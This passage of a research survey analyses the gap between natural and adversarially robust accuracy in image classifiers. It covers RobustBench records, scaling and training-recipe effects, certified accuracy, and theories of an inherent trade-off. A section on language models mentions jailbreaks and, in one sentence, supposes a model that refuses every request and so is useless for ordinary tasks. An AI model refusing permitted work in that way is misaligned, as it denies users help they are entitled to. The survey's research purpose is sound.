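| 2023 | Modified WRN-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 22.2 | 4.3 | 28.4 |
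| 2024 | WRN-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 20.0 | 4.2 | 25.8 |
| 2025 | ViT-L/2 | 95.76% | 74.97% | 20.8 | 5.9 | 24.5 |

From 2017 to 2024, the gap between natural and robust accuracy fell by half in percentage points, and so did the distance to the best non-robust model. The ratio of robust error to natural error hardly changed, because both errors fell by half too. The 2024 model of Bartoldson and colleagues is still wrong about four times as often under attack as it is without an attack.

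The 2025 record, a vision transformer by Wu and colleagues, improved on the 2024 model by only one of the three measures, the distance to the best non-robust model. It makes fewer errors than the 2024 model both with and without an attack, but natural error fell by a third and robust error by only 5%. As a result, its gap is 0.8 points wider and its error ratio is much higher. With 10,000 test images, each gap has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so chance could explain the wider gap but not the higher ratio.

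RobustBench does not show this record. Its tables still ranked the 2024 model first in May 2026, and Bunzel found in July that the leaderboard's newest model was from 2024. Bunzel also gives 75.28% for a network called MeanSparse, which would beat every model in the table. RobustBench lists MeanSparse at 73.10% because it uses the lowest accuracy found under any reliable attack.

The 2026 network of oscillating units, with 76.63% robust and 86.81% natural accuracy, would have a gap of 10.2 points. This would be smaller than the 2024 record model's gap, but about 70% of the difference comes from the newer network's lower natural accuracy.

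### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy has risen, but its gap with natural accuracy has widened in percentage points. On ImageNet, where the perturbation budget is 4/255, the gap has narrowed faster than on CIFAR-10. The best non-robust models in Bunzel's lists have natural accuracies of 96.08% on CIFAR-100 and 91.0% on ImageNet.

| Test set | Year | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap in points | Error ratio | Distance to best non-robust model |
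|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2019 | 59.23% | 28.42% | 30.8 | 1.8 | 67.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2020 | 69.15% | 36.88% | 32.3 | 2.0 | 59.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2023 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 32.6 | 2.3 | 53.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2025 | 82.45% | 44.07% | 38.4 | 3.2 | 52.0 |
| ImageNet | 2019 | 62.56% | 29.22% | 33.3 | 1.9 | 61.8 |
| ImageNet | 2020 | 68.46% | 38.14% | 30.3 | 2.0 | 52.9 |
| ImageNet | 2022 | 73.76% | 47.60% | 26.2 | 2.0 | 43.4 |
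| ImageNet | 2023 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 18.9 | 1.9 | 31.3 |
| ImageNet | 2024 | 83.9% | 71.0% | 12.9 | 1.8 | 20.0 |

The last ImageNet row is the billion-parameter AdvXL network of Wang and colleagues, which is also missing from the RobustBench tables. The ImageNet gap on that leaderboard is therefore 19 points instead of 13. The ImageNet error ratio has stayed close to 2 throughout. It is lower than on CIFAR-10 mainly because ImageNet models make many more errors on unaltered images.

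A model with a wider gap can also be more useful. MixedNUTS, which is on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list, combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one. It has 83.08% natural accuracy and 41.80% robust accuracy, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the 2023 record holder. Its gap is wider, at 41.3 points instead of 32.6, but it gains almost eight points on unaltered images and loses less than one under attack.

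### The cost in natural accuracy

Bunzel measures only how much natural accuracy robust models lose. The table shows the average loss in percentage points across the models on each RobustBench list. The middle column compares each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a related design, and the last column includes only pairs with exactly the same design.

| Test | Below the best ordinary model | Below a similar ordinary model | Exact matches only |
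|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Comparisons between inexactly matched networks can be misleading. One robust network appears to beat its ordinary counterpart by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 limit. Its figures match those of a WRN-70-16 trained on extra images, which Bunzel compared with a smaller ordinary network, WRN-40-8.

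*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) trained ordinary and adversarially robust versions of one transformer design, XCiT, at three sizes on ImageNet. From smallest to largest, the ordinary versions reached natural accuracies of 80.4%, 81.7% and 82.7%, while RobustBench lists the robust versions at 72.3%, 74.0% and 73.8%. The gap did not narrow as the networks grew. It was about 8 points for the two smaller networks and 9 for the largest, though the largest was trained against a stronger attack than the other two.

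AdvXL has used scale to partly make up for the natural accuracy lost to robust training. Its natural accuracy of 83.9% is higher than the 82.6% of the median non-robust model on Bunzel's ImageNet list, though still seven points below the best. But AdvXL trained on over a billion images, so its accuracy might have been higher without robust training.

Developers also choose how much natural accuracy to give up. Wu and colleagues trained their smaller transformer, ViT-B/2, with different values of β, the weight on the robustness term in the TRADES loss.

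| β | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap in points | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.21% | 71.22% | 24.0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 94.35% | 71.31% | 23.0 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 94.07% | 71.06% | 23.0 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 93.39% | 70.98% | 22.4 | 4.4 |
| 6 | 93.07% | 70.69% | 22.4 | 4.2 |

Robust accuracy varies by only 0.6 points, so raising β above 3 lowers natural accuracy with almost no effect on robust accuracy. It still makes both the gap and the error ratio look better. The 2025 record used β = 3 and the 2024 record used β = 5, which probably explains much of the jump in the error ratio between them. At much lower values, raising β does improve robust accuracy at the expense of natural accuracy, as Zhang and colleagues' tests on a small ResNet showed.

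### Scale and better recipes

Some of the record models differ in only one or two ways, so the progress on CIFAR-10 can be roughly divided among those differences. The next table includes other RobustBench models to fill in the steps between records. For 2023, it uses the standard WRN-70-16 (70.69%) instead of the modified one.

| Years | Main change | Robust accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
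| 2017–2019 | TRADES loss and early stopping | +7.3 | −9.7 |
| 2019 | 500,000 extra web images | +6.5 | −1.7 |
| 2019–2020 | Better training settings for the same network | +3.2 | −3.4 |
| 2020 | WRN-70-16 instead of WRN-28-10 | +3.1 | −1.5 |
| 2020–2021 | Patches pasted between training images | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| 2021–2023 | 50 million generated images and longer training | +4.1 | −3.1 |
| 2023–2024 | About seven times the compute, with more and better images | +3.0 | −2.6 |
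| 2024–2025 | Vision transformer and lower β | +1.3 | +0.8 |

Scale, meaning larger networks, more data and more compute, added about 17 of the 29 points gained in robust accuracy. Changes to the recipe or architecture added the other 12 or so, but they account for more than half of the narrowing of the gap. Most of their effect on the gap came from the first step, which also lowered natural accuracy by more than two points. Since the 2019 record, the gap has narrowed by 9 points, about 7 of them due to scale.

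This division is approximate because the steps interact. For example, long training helps only when there are enough images. The 2025 transformer also used roughly 1.4 times as much compute as the 2024 record holder.

Controlled experiments suggest that adding data narrows the gap more consistently than enlarging the network. When Huang and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned a ConvNeXt and a vision transformer on ImageNet, adding 4 million generated images narrowed the gap by about 2.4 points for both networks. Adding a diffusion model's features as a training signal then raised both natural and robust accuracy, but left the ConvNeXt's gap almost unchanged and widened the transformer's by 1.5 points. Results for network size alone are mixed. When Singh and colleagues tripled the size of their ConvNeXt, the gap narrowed by 0.7 points with 50 passes through the data and by about 3.5 points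 with 250 to 300 passes. When Wang and colleagues enlarged only their vision transformer, the gap widened by about a point.

Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of data on CIFAR-10 by changing the share of generated images in training. They kept the network (ViT-B/2) and the number of passes fixed, and measured accuracy against 40 steps of PGD.

| Share of generated images | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap in points | Distance to best non-robust model |
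|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% | 20.3 | 42.7 |
| 10% | 88.9% | 62.6% | 26.3 | 36.9 |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% | 22.0 | 28.2 |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% | 20.6 | 25.7 |

Raising the share of generated images from 10% to 90% increased both natural and robust accuracy and narrowed the gap between them by almost six points. But the network trained without generated images has the smallest gap, even though it is by far the worst of the four. Ranking the networks by their distance to the best non-robust model puts them in the correct order.

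### Larger perturbations

The gap also depends on how much the attacker may change each image. Huang and colleagues tested networks at the perturbation limit used in training and at 2/255. The first three rows are CIFAR-10 networks, and the last is an ImageNet network.

| Network | Natural accuracy | Robust at 2/255 | Gap at 2/255 | Robust at training budget | Gap at training budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
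| WRN-34-10, no generated images | 84.62% | 78.58% | 6.0 | 55.27% (8/255) | 29.4 |
| WRN-70-16, 50 million generated images | 93.25% | 89.71% | 3.5 | 70.69% (8/255) | 22.6 |
| ViT-B/2, 50 million and diffusion features | 95.13% | 91.74% | 3.4 | 72.03% (8/255) | 23.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B, 4 million and diffusion features | 76.30% | 67.48% | 8.8 | 56.42% (4/255) | 19.9 |

For the WRN-70-16, quadrupling the perturbation budget makes the gap more than six times as wide. At 2/255, the best CIFAR-10 networks lose less than four points, while the ImageNet network loses almost nine. ImageNet's smaller gap at the usual budgets is therefore partly due to its smaller budget. The comparison somewhat favours the CIFAR-10 networks, because they trained against attacks twice as large.

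Training for a larger perturbation budget also lowers natural accuracy, so the gap between natural and robust accuracy can understate how much accuracy is lost. Hu and colleagues trained separate two-billion-parameter LipNeXt networks on ImageNet for certified ℓ2 radii of 36/255 and 1. Although the second radius is seven times as large, the gap between natural and certified accuracy was only slightly wider, at 18.6 points compared with 15.8. But natural accuracy fell from 57.0% to 41.0%, and certified accuracy fell by 19 points.

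### Certified accuracy

Hu and colleagues' width test on 400 ImageNet classes, at a certified radius of 1, shows how scale affects the certified gap.

| Channels | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy | Gap in points | Share of correct answers certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 40.5% | 22.9% | 17.6 | 56.5% |
| 1,456 | 43.5% | 24.5% | 19.0 | 56.3% |
| 2,048 | 45.8% | 26.2% | 19.6 | 57.2% |
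| 2,896 | 48.5% | 28.2% | 20.3 | 58.1% |
| 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% | 21.7 | 58.0% |

Widening the network raised certified accuracy by 7 points and natural accuracy by 11, so the gap grew by 4 points. Among correctly classified images, the share that were certified rose by less than two points. The wider networks have higher certified accuracy mainly because they classify more images correctly.

A worse model can have both a smaller gap and a higher certified share. LiResNet, an earlier Lipschitz network, had a natural accuracy of only 18.8% on the full ImageNet test and certified 14.2% of images at a radius of 1. Its gap was 4.6 points and its certified share was 76%. The largest LipNeXt has a gap of 18.6 points and a share of 55%, but it certifies 22.4% of images and classifies more than twice as many correctly as LiResNet.

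### Why language models have no comparable figure

For a single classification task, the gap is easy to calculate from an attack success rate:

gap = natural accuracy × attack success rate

A spam filter with 98% natural accuracy and a 5% attack success rate has a gap of 4.9 points, but this figure applies to one attack at one level of effort. On images, the limit ε fixes the set of allowed changes, so each model has a definite robust accuracy even against an attacker with unlimited compute. Attacks on language models have no such agreed limit, so attackers can write longer texts, make more attempts or switch to a different method.

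For jailbreaks, it is also unclear how to define the gap. Natural accuracy would come from ordinary tasks, such as exam questions, while the attack success rate comes from harmful requests that the model should refuse. Because the two scores come from different inputs, the difference between them has no clear meaning. For example, a model that refused everything would resist every jailbreak but be useless for ordinary tasks.

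Chatbots are also harder to score. An image classifier's answer can be checked against the label, but researchers usually need another model to judge whether a chatbot has complied with a harmful request or followed a planted instruction. Nguyen and colleagues found with GPT-5.4 that changing the scoring method can change the success rate considerably. Chatbots also usually choose their words partly at random, which RobustBench does not allow.

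## Whether some gap must remain

The record-holding models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet still lose 13 to 38 points of accuracy under attack. Some researchers argue that accuracy and robustness conflict in the data, so no amount of scaling can achieve both. Others attribute the gap to a shortage of training examples, a benchmark that alters some images so much that their labels no longer apply, or a basic difference between how networks and people classify images.

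### A trade-off built into the data

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known argument that robustness and accuracy unavoidably conflict. It uses an invented task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each example has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

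With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the strong feature alone gives the right class 95% of the time, and a single weak feature does so only 51% of the time. But the average of all the weak features has a mean of size 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for natural accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can shift the mean of each weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03, so the weak features of class +1 look exactly like those of class −1. The averaging classifier is then right only 0.1% of the time. The attack can move the strong feature only from 1 to 0.94, so a classifier that uses only its sign is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

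No classifier can combine the two advantages. On unaltered data, the strong feature is wrong in 5% of examples. A classifier with 99% natural accuracy must get at least four fifths of these right, so it must usually follow the weak features when they contradict the strong one. But an attack on an example whose strong feature is right creates the same contradiction, so the classifier gets at most a fifth of these examples right. Since they make up 95% of the data, its robust accuracy is at most 19%. In general, if natural accuracy is 1 − δ, robust accuracy is at most δ × p/(1 − p), which here is 19δ.

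| Natural accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

More data would not help, because the limit applies even to a classifier that knows the distribution perfectly. However, the theorem allows a model's natural and robust accuracy to be equal. They are equal for the classifier that uses only the strong feature, but its natural accuracy is almost five points below that of the best ordinary classifier.

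Zhang and colleagues gave a simpler example, in which the input x lies between 0 and 1 and the label alternates between stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes is always right on unaltered data but always wrong under attack, because every point is within ε of a stripe with the other label. A classifier that gives every input the same label is right half the time, with or without an attack.

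Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers for MNIST digits. Ordinary training gave weight even to weakly predictive features, while adversarial training gave none to features below a certain strength. When they trained an ordinary classifier on only the more predictive features, it became robust without adversarial training. Adding weaker features raised its natural accuracy but made it less robust. This shows that ordinary training uses fragile features, but it doesn't show that high accuracy on photographs requires them.

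People seem to be a counterexample, since they recognise objects accurately and small changes to an image rarely confuse them. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore.

### How far apart the classes are

In the striped example, the conflict arises because the classes touch. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) checked whether classes in real image sets come that close by measuring the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. If this distance is always more than 2ε, an attacker can't turn images from two classes into the same picture.

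| Dataset | Budget ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (some of the classes) | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures leave out a few duplicates with conflicting labels and a few very noisy images. The classes would also be far enough apart at the larger budgets that other studies use (0.3 for MNIST and 4/255 for ImageNet).

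Yang and colleagues then proved that when classes are separated, there is always a classifier that is both accurate and robust. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. In CIFAR-10, images from different classes are at least 0.212 apart, so an image changed by less than half that distance is still closest to its own class and is labeled correctly. Half the distance is 0.106, or about 27/255, more than three times the usual limit on attacks. They conclude that the trade-off in image classification comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic.

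*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) supports the same conclusion. It bounds the lowest loss any classifier could have under attack on the CIFAR-10 training images. The upper bound rises sharply only at ℓ2 budgets of 4.5 or more, about nine times the usual limit.

Both results cover only a finite set of images, though, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs do not guarantee perfect accuracy on the whole distribution. A sample from Tsipras and colleagues' task would pass the same test, even though that task has a provable trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Among 50,000 examples with the numbers used above, even the closest two from opposite classes would differ by about 4 in some feature, while 2ε is only 0.12. The ℓ∞ distance depends only on the feature that differs most, and with 10,000 noisy features, at least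 one almost always differs a lot. The measured distances therefore show that a robust rule exists for the images in the dataset, but not that one exists for new images.

Even when a robust rule exists for the whole distribution, it may be impossible to learn. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* proves this for a family of artificial tasks. In each task, robust features determine the label by a rule that differs between tasks, and the sign of one fragile feature also gives the label. A perfectly robust classifier exists for every task, and a simple learning method always reaches 100% natural accuracy by using the fragile feature. But every learning method has an average robust accuracy below 51%, barely better than guessing. The family includes tasks with arbitrary rules, so real images may be much easier.

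Yang and colleagues' experiments also suggest that learning is the difficulty. An adversarially trained network had about 93% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images and 44% on the test images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, raised the robust accuracy of a TRADES network on test images from 48.6% to 52.3% without lowering its natural accuracy. Dropout did not help a network trained with plain PGD.

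### Too few examples

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed how limited data can cause a trade-off even when a perfect robust model exists. Earlier theory had explained why robustness itself needs more examples, but they asked why training on correctly labelled altered examples should make a model worse on unaltered ones.

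A version of their example has two features, x₁ and x₂, and the true rule is y = x₁. The learner chooses the smallest weights that fit its data:

1. With no informative examples, it sets both weights to 0. The weight on x₂ is right and the weight on x₁ is wrong.
2. Add the example (1, 1) with its correct label, 1. The smallest weights that fit are ½ and ½. The weight on x₁ has improved, but the weight on x₂ is now wrong.
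3. If x₁ has a variance of 1 and x₂ a variance of 10, the average squared error has risen from 1 to 2.75.
4. Add a second example, (1, −1), also with label 1. Only the weights 1 and 0 fit both examples, so the error falls to zero.

Adversarial training can do the same kind of damage, because the altered examples force the model to fit local details, which makes its predictions elsewhere worse. This problem disappears with enough data.

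On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced natural accuracy less as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues had seen nearly the opposite, with adversarial training improving natural accuracy when there were few examples, mainly on MNIST, and starting to reduce it when there were more. These trends came from different datasets and attacks, and neither shows what would happen with unlimited data.

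Stronger support comes from robust self-training, the method Carmon and colleagues used to add unlabelled images. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in linear regression, with noiseless labels and unlimited unlabelled data, it makes robust error equal to natural error without making natural error worse than ordinary training does. On CIFAR-10, adding 500,000 unlabelled images to plain PGD training raised natural accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% and robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%, which narrowed the gap from 41.5 points to 33.3. An ordinary network still had a higher natural accuracy of 95.2%. When trained against weaker attacks, the self-trained network was more accurate than the ordinary one on unaltered images at every training set size, though only the self-trained network had seen the unlabelled images.

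Raghunathan and colleagues assume that an altered image keeps its label. They reason that attacks are meant to be imperceptible, so a person could classify images without trading accuracy for robustness.

### Images that no longer show their label

Bartoldson and colleagues tested that assumption on the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images that their record-setting network got wrong. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 each chose one of the ten classes for every image and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people later classified the unaltered originals.

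An image counted as valid if at least two of the four people judging it chose its original label, or if one of them did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people made the same mistake, because the attack had created a clear picture of something else. In one case, a horse had become a dog. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

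To estimate human accuracy on all 10,000 attacked test images, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed people would correctly classify the 7,371 images the network got right. This gave an average of 90.46% for the three people, close to the fitted plateau of about 90% for networks. The same calculation for GPT-4 gives 85.31%.

| | All images | Valid images only | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 73.71% | 79.49% | +5.8 |
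| People (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% | +6.0 |
| Difference in points | 16.8 | 17.0 | +0.2 |

Invalid images make up 28% of the network's failures. They are a reason not to expect 100% accuracy on this benchmark, but they don't explain why the network does worse than people, because removing them leaves the difference between the two unchanged. Without them, the gap between the network's natural and robust accuracy would still be at least 13 points, compared with 20 on the full test set.

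The estimate of human accuracy is rough because it comes from only three people, all authors or colleagues who knew the dataset and the purpose of the study. Their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, which implies that they also misclassified at least a tenth of the originals. Three or four of the 9.5 percentage points of estimated human error are therefore unrelated to the attack.

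The comparison also favours people, because the images were optimised to fool the network. Images optimised against a particular person would presumably fool that person more often. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore describe their figure as an upper bound on average human performance, not a measure of human robustness.

These results are compatible with the distances that Yang and colleagues measured. No dog photograph in CIFAR-10 lies within 8/255 of a horse photograph, but a change of up to 8/255 can make a horse photograph look like a dog. Because the dog and horse photographs are this far apart, some possible classifier would still label the altered image "horse", which the benchmark would count as correct. That classifier would have to work out what the original image showed. It can do this for images it has stored, but with a new image, the change may have removed the information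 it needs.

Invalid images can also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that looked partly like a dog after the weaker ten-step attack used in training. A network trained on such images learns to give the wrong answer for what they show. Bartoldson and colleagues also cite evidence that attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary ones, so this problem may grow as networks become more robust.

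Even some unaltered images could belong to more than one class, so an ideal classifier would still make errors. Requiring robustness increases this unavoidable error, because the classifier must give one answer for a whole neighbourhood of each image, and neighbourhoods near class boundaries mix labels. In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) estimate that this limits certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 to at most 67.49%. The best method had reached 62.84% by 2023.

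This limit is hard to reconcile with attack results. It comes from the data rather than the proof method, so it should apply to every classifier. Certified training scores far below 62.84% at 8/255, so these figures must refer to a smaller perturbation budget. But networks already keep almost 75% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and about 90% at 2/255. Either the attacks miss many errors, or the estimate overstates how ambiguous the images are.

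### How many images a network classifies as a cat

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a geometric explanation. It defines a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. For "cat", this includes cat photographs and a vast number of images that look like noise to a person.

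To sample the set, they start from random noise and adjust the image step by step until the network's confidence passes 90%. They then measure how many dimensions the samples occupy, using the participation ratio:

dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance of the samples in one direction. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the result is k.

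For an ordinary Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, the dimension was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a participation ratio of over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP's figures were similarly high, even when the researchers replaced the class name with random letters.

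A set with almost as many dimensions as the image space tends to pass close to every image. Salvatore and colleagues calculated this for randomly placed ellipsoids in 3,072 dimensions. The average squared distance from a random image to a low-dimensional ellipsoid is about 500, nearly the same as between two random images, but the average to a full-dimensional ellipsoid of the size they estimated is about 50. If a network's "cat" set is that close to every dog photograph, an attacker needs only a small change to make the network classify a dog as a cat.

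To test this, they compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different robust accuracies, mostly from RobustBench. The networks with higher robust accuracy had sets that were lower-dimensional and further from random images. They found the same trends on ImageNet. But even for the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, the sets had a participation ratio of about 250, roughly 25 times that of photographs, and the neighbour method gave about 150.

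The samples looked like noise in almost every case. The exceptions came from the most robust networks and the classes with the lowest dimensions. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, samples for horse, dog and deer were recognisable, and their sets had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that networks cannot become fully robust until these dimensions fall to human levels, but a correlation across 18 networks does not establish that. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small changes, and that alone could both increase robustness and shrink the set. One network had 43.21% robust accuracy with participation ratios ranging from 1,397 to 3,016, so substantial robustness is possible even when the dimensions are very high.

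The confidence threshold may also exaggerate the trend. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident on test images that they classify correctly, while standard networks are often at least 95% confident. A 90% threshold therefore excludes many ordinary photographs from a robust network's set but few from a standard network's. The comparison also defines the human set narrowly, because people recognise cats in drawings and distorted pictures as well as in photographs.

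### What each explanation predicts for further scaling

If the trade-off is inherent, scale will improve robust models only until they reach the best compromise that the data allow. Their natural accuracy should then level off below that of ordinary models, or rise only if robustness falls. This has not happened yet on CIFAR-10, where each record since 2017 has raised both accuracies. But the latest record holder's natural accuracy is still almost four points below that of the best ordinary model, so the two could still conflict as models close that gap. We can't use the theorem to predict where the conflict would begin, because nobody knows how much of the accuracy on real photographs depends on fragile features.

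If limited data is the cause, the gap should keep shrinking as developers add new images, and images from a generator trained on the same 50,000 photographs should help less. Results so far fit this fairly well. On CIFAR-10, better generated images left the gap unchanged. On ImageNet, the gap narrowed from about 20 points for the smallest AdvXL network to 13 for the largest, which trained on over a billion real images. But the largest network also had more parameters, more compute and higher-resolution images. A cleaner test would add tens of millions of new photographs to CIFAR-10 and keep the rest of the training setup fixed.

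Invalid images would create a ceiling that scale cannot remove. With 727 of them among the 10,000 test images, a network that classified every valid image correctly would score about 93%, plus any invalid images it guessed correctly. Under that ceiling, the current record of 74.97% leaves room for about 18 points of improvement. The ceiling should rise if researchers use a smaller perturbation budget or remove the invalid images. It could also fall as networks improve, because attacks on more robust networks seem to produce more images that mislead people.

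If Salvatore and colleagues are right, scale will help only as far as it shrinks the set of images that a network confidently assigns to each class. The dimension of this set has already fallen from about 3,060 to 250, but it would have to fall another 25-fold to match that of photographs. They suggest that diffusion-generated training images help by bringing this set closer to real photographs. Their 18 networks differ in training method as well as in size, data and compute, so the results don't show how quickly the dimension falls with scale alone.
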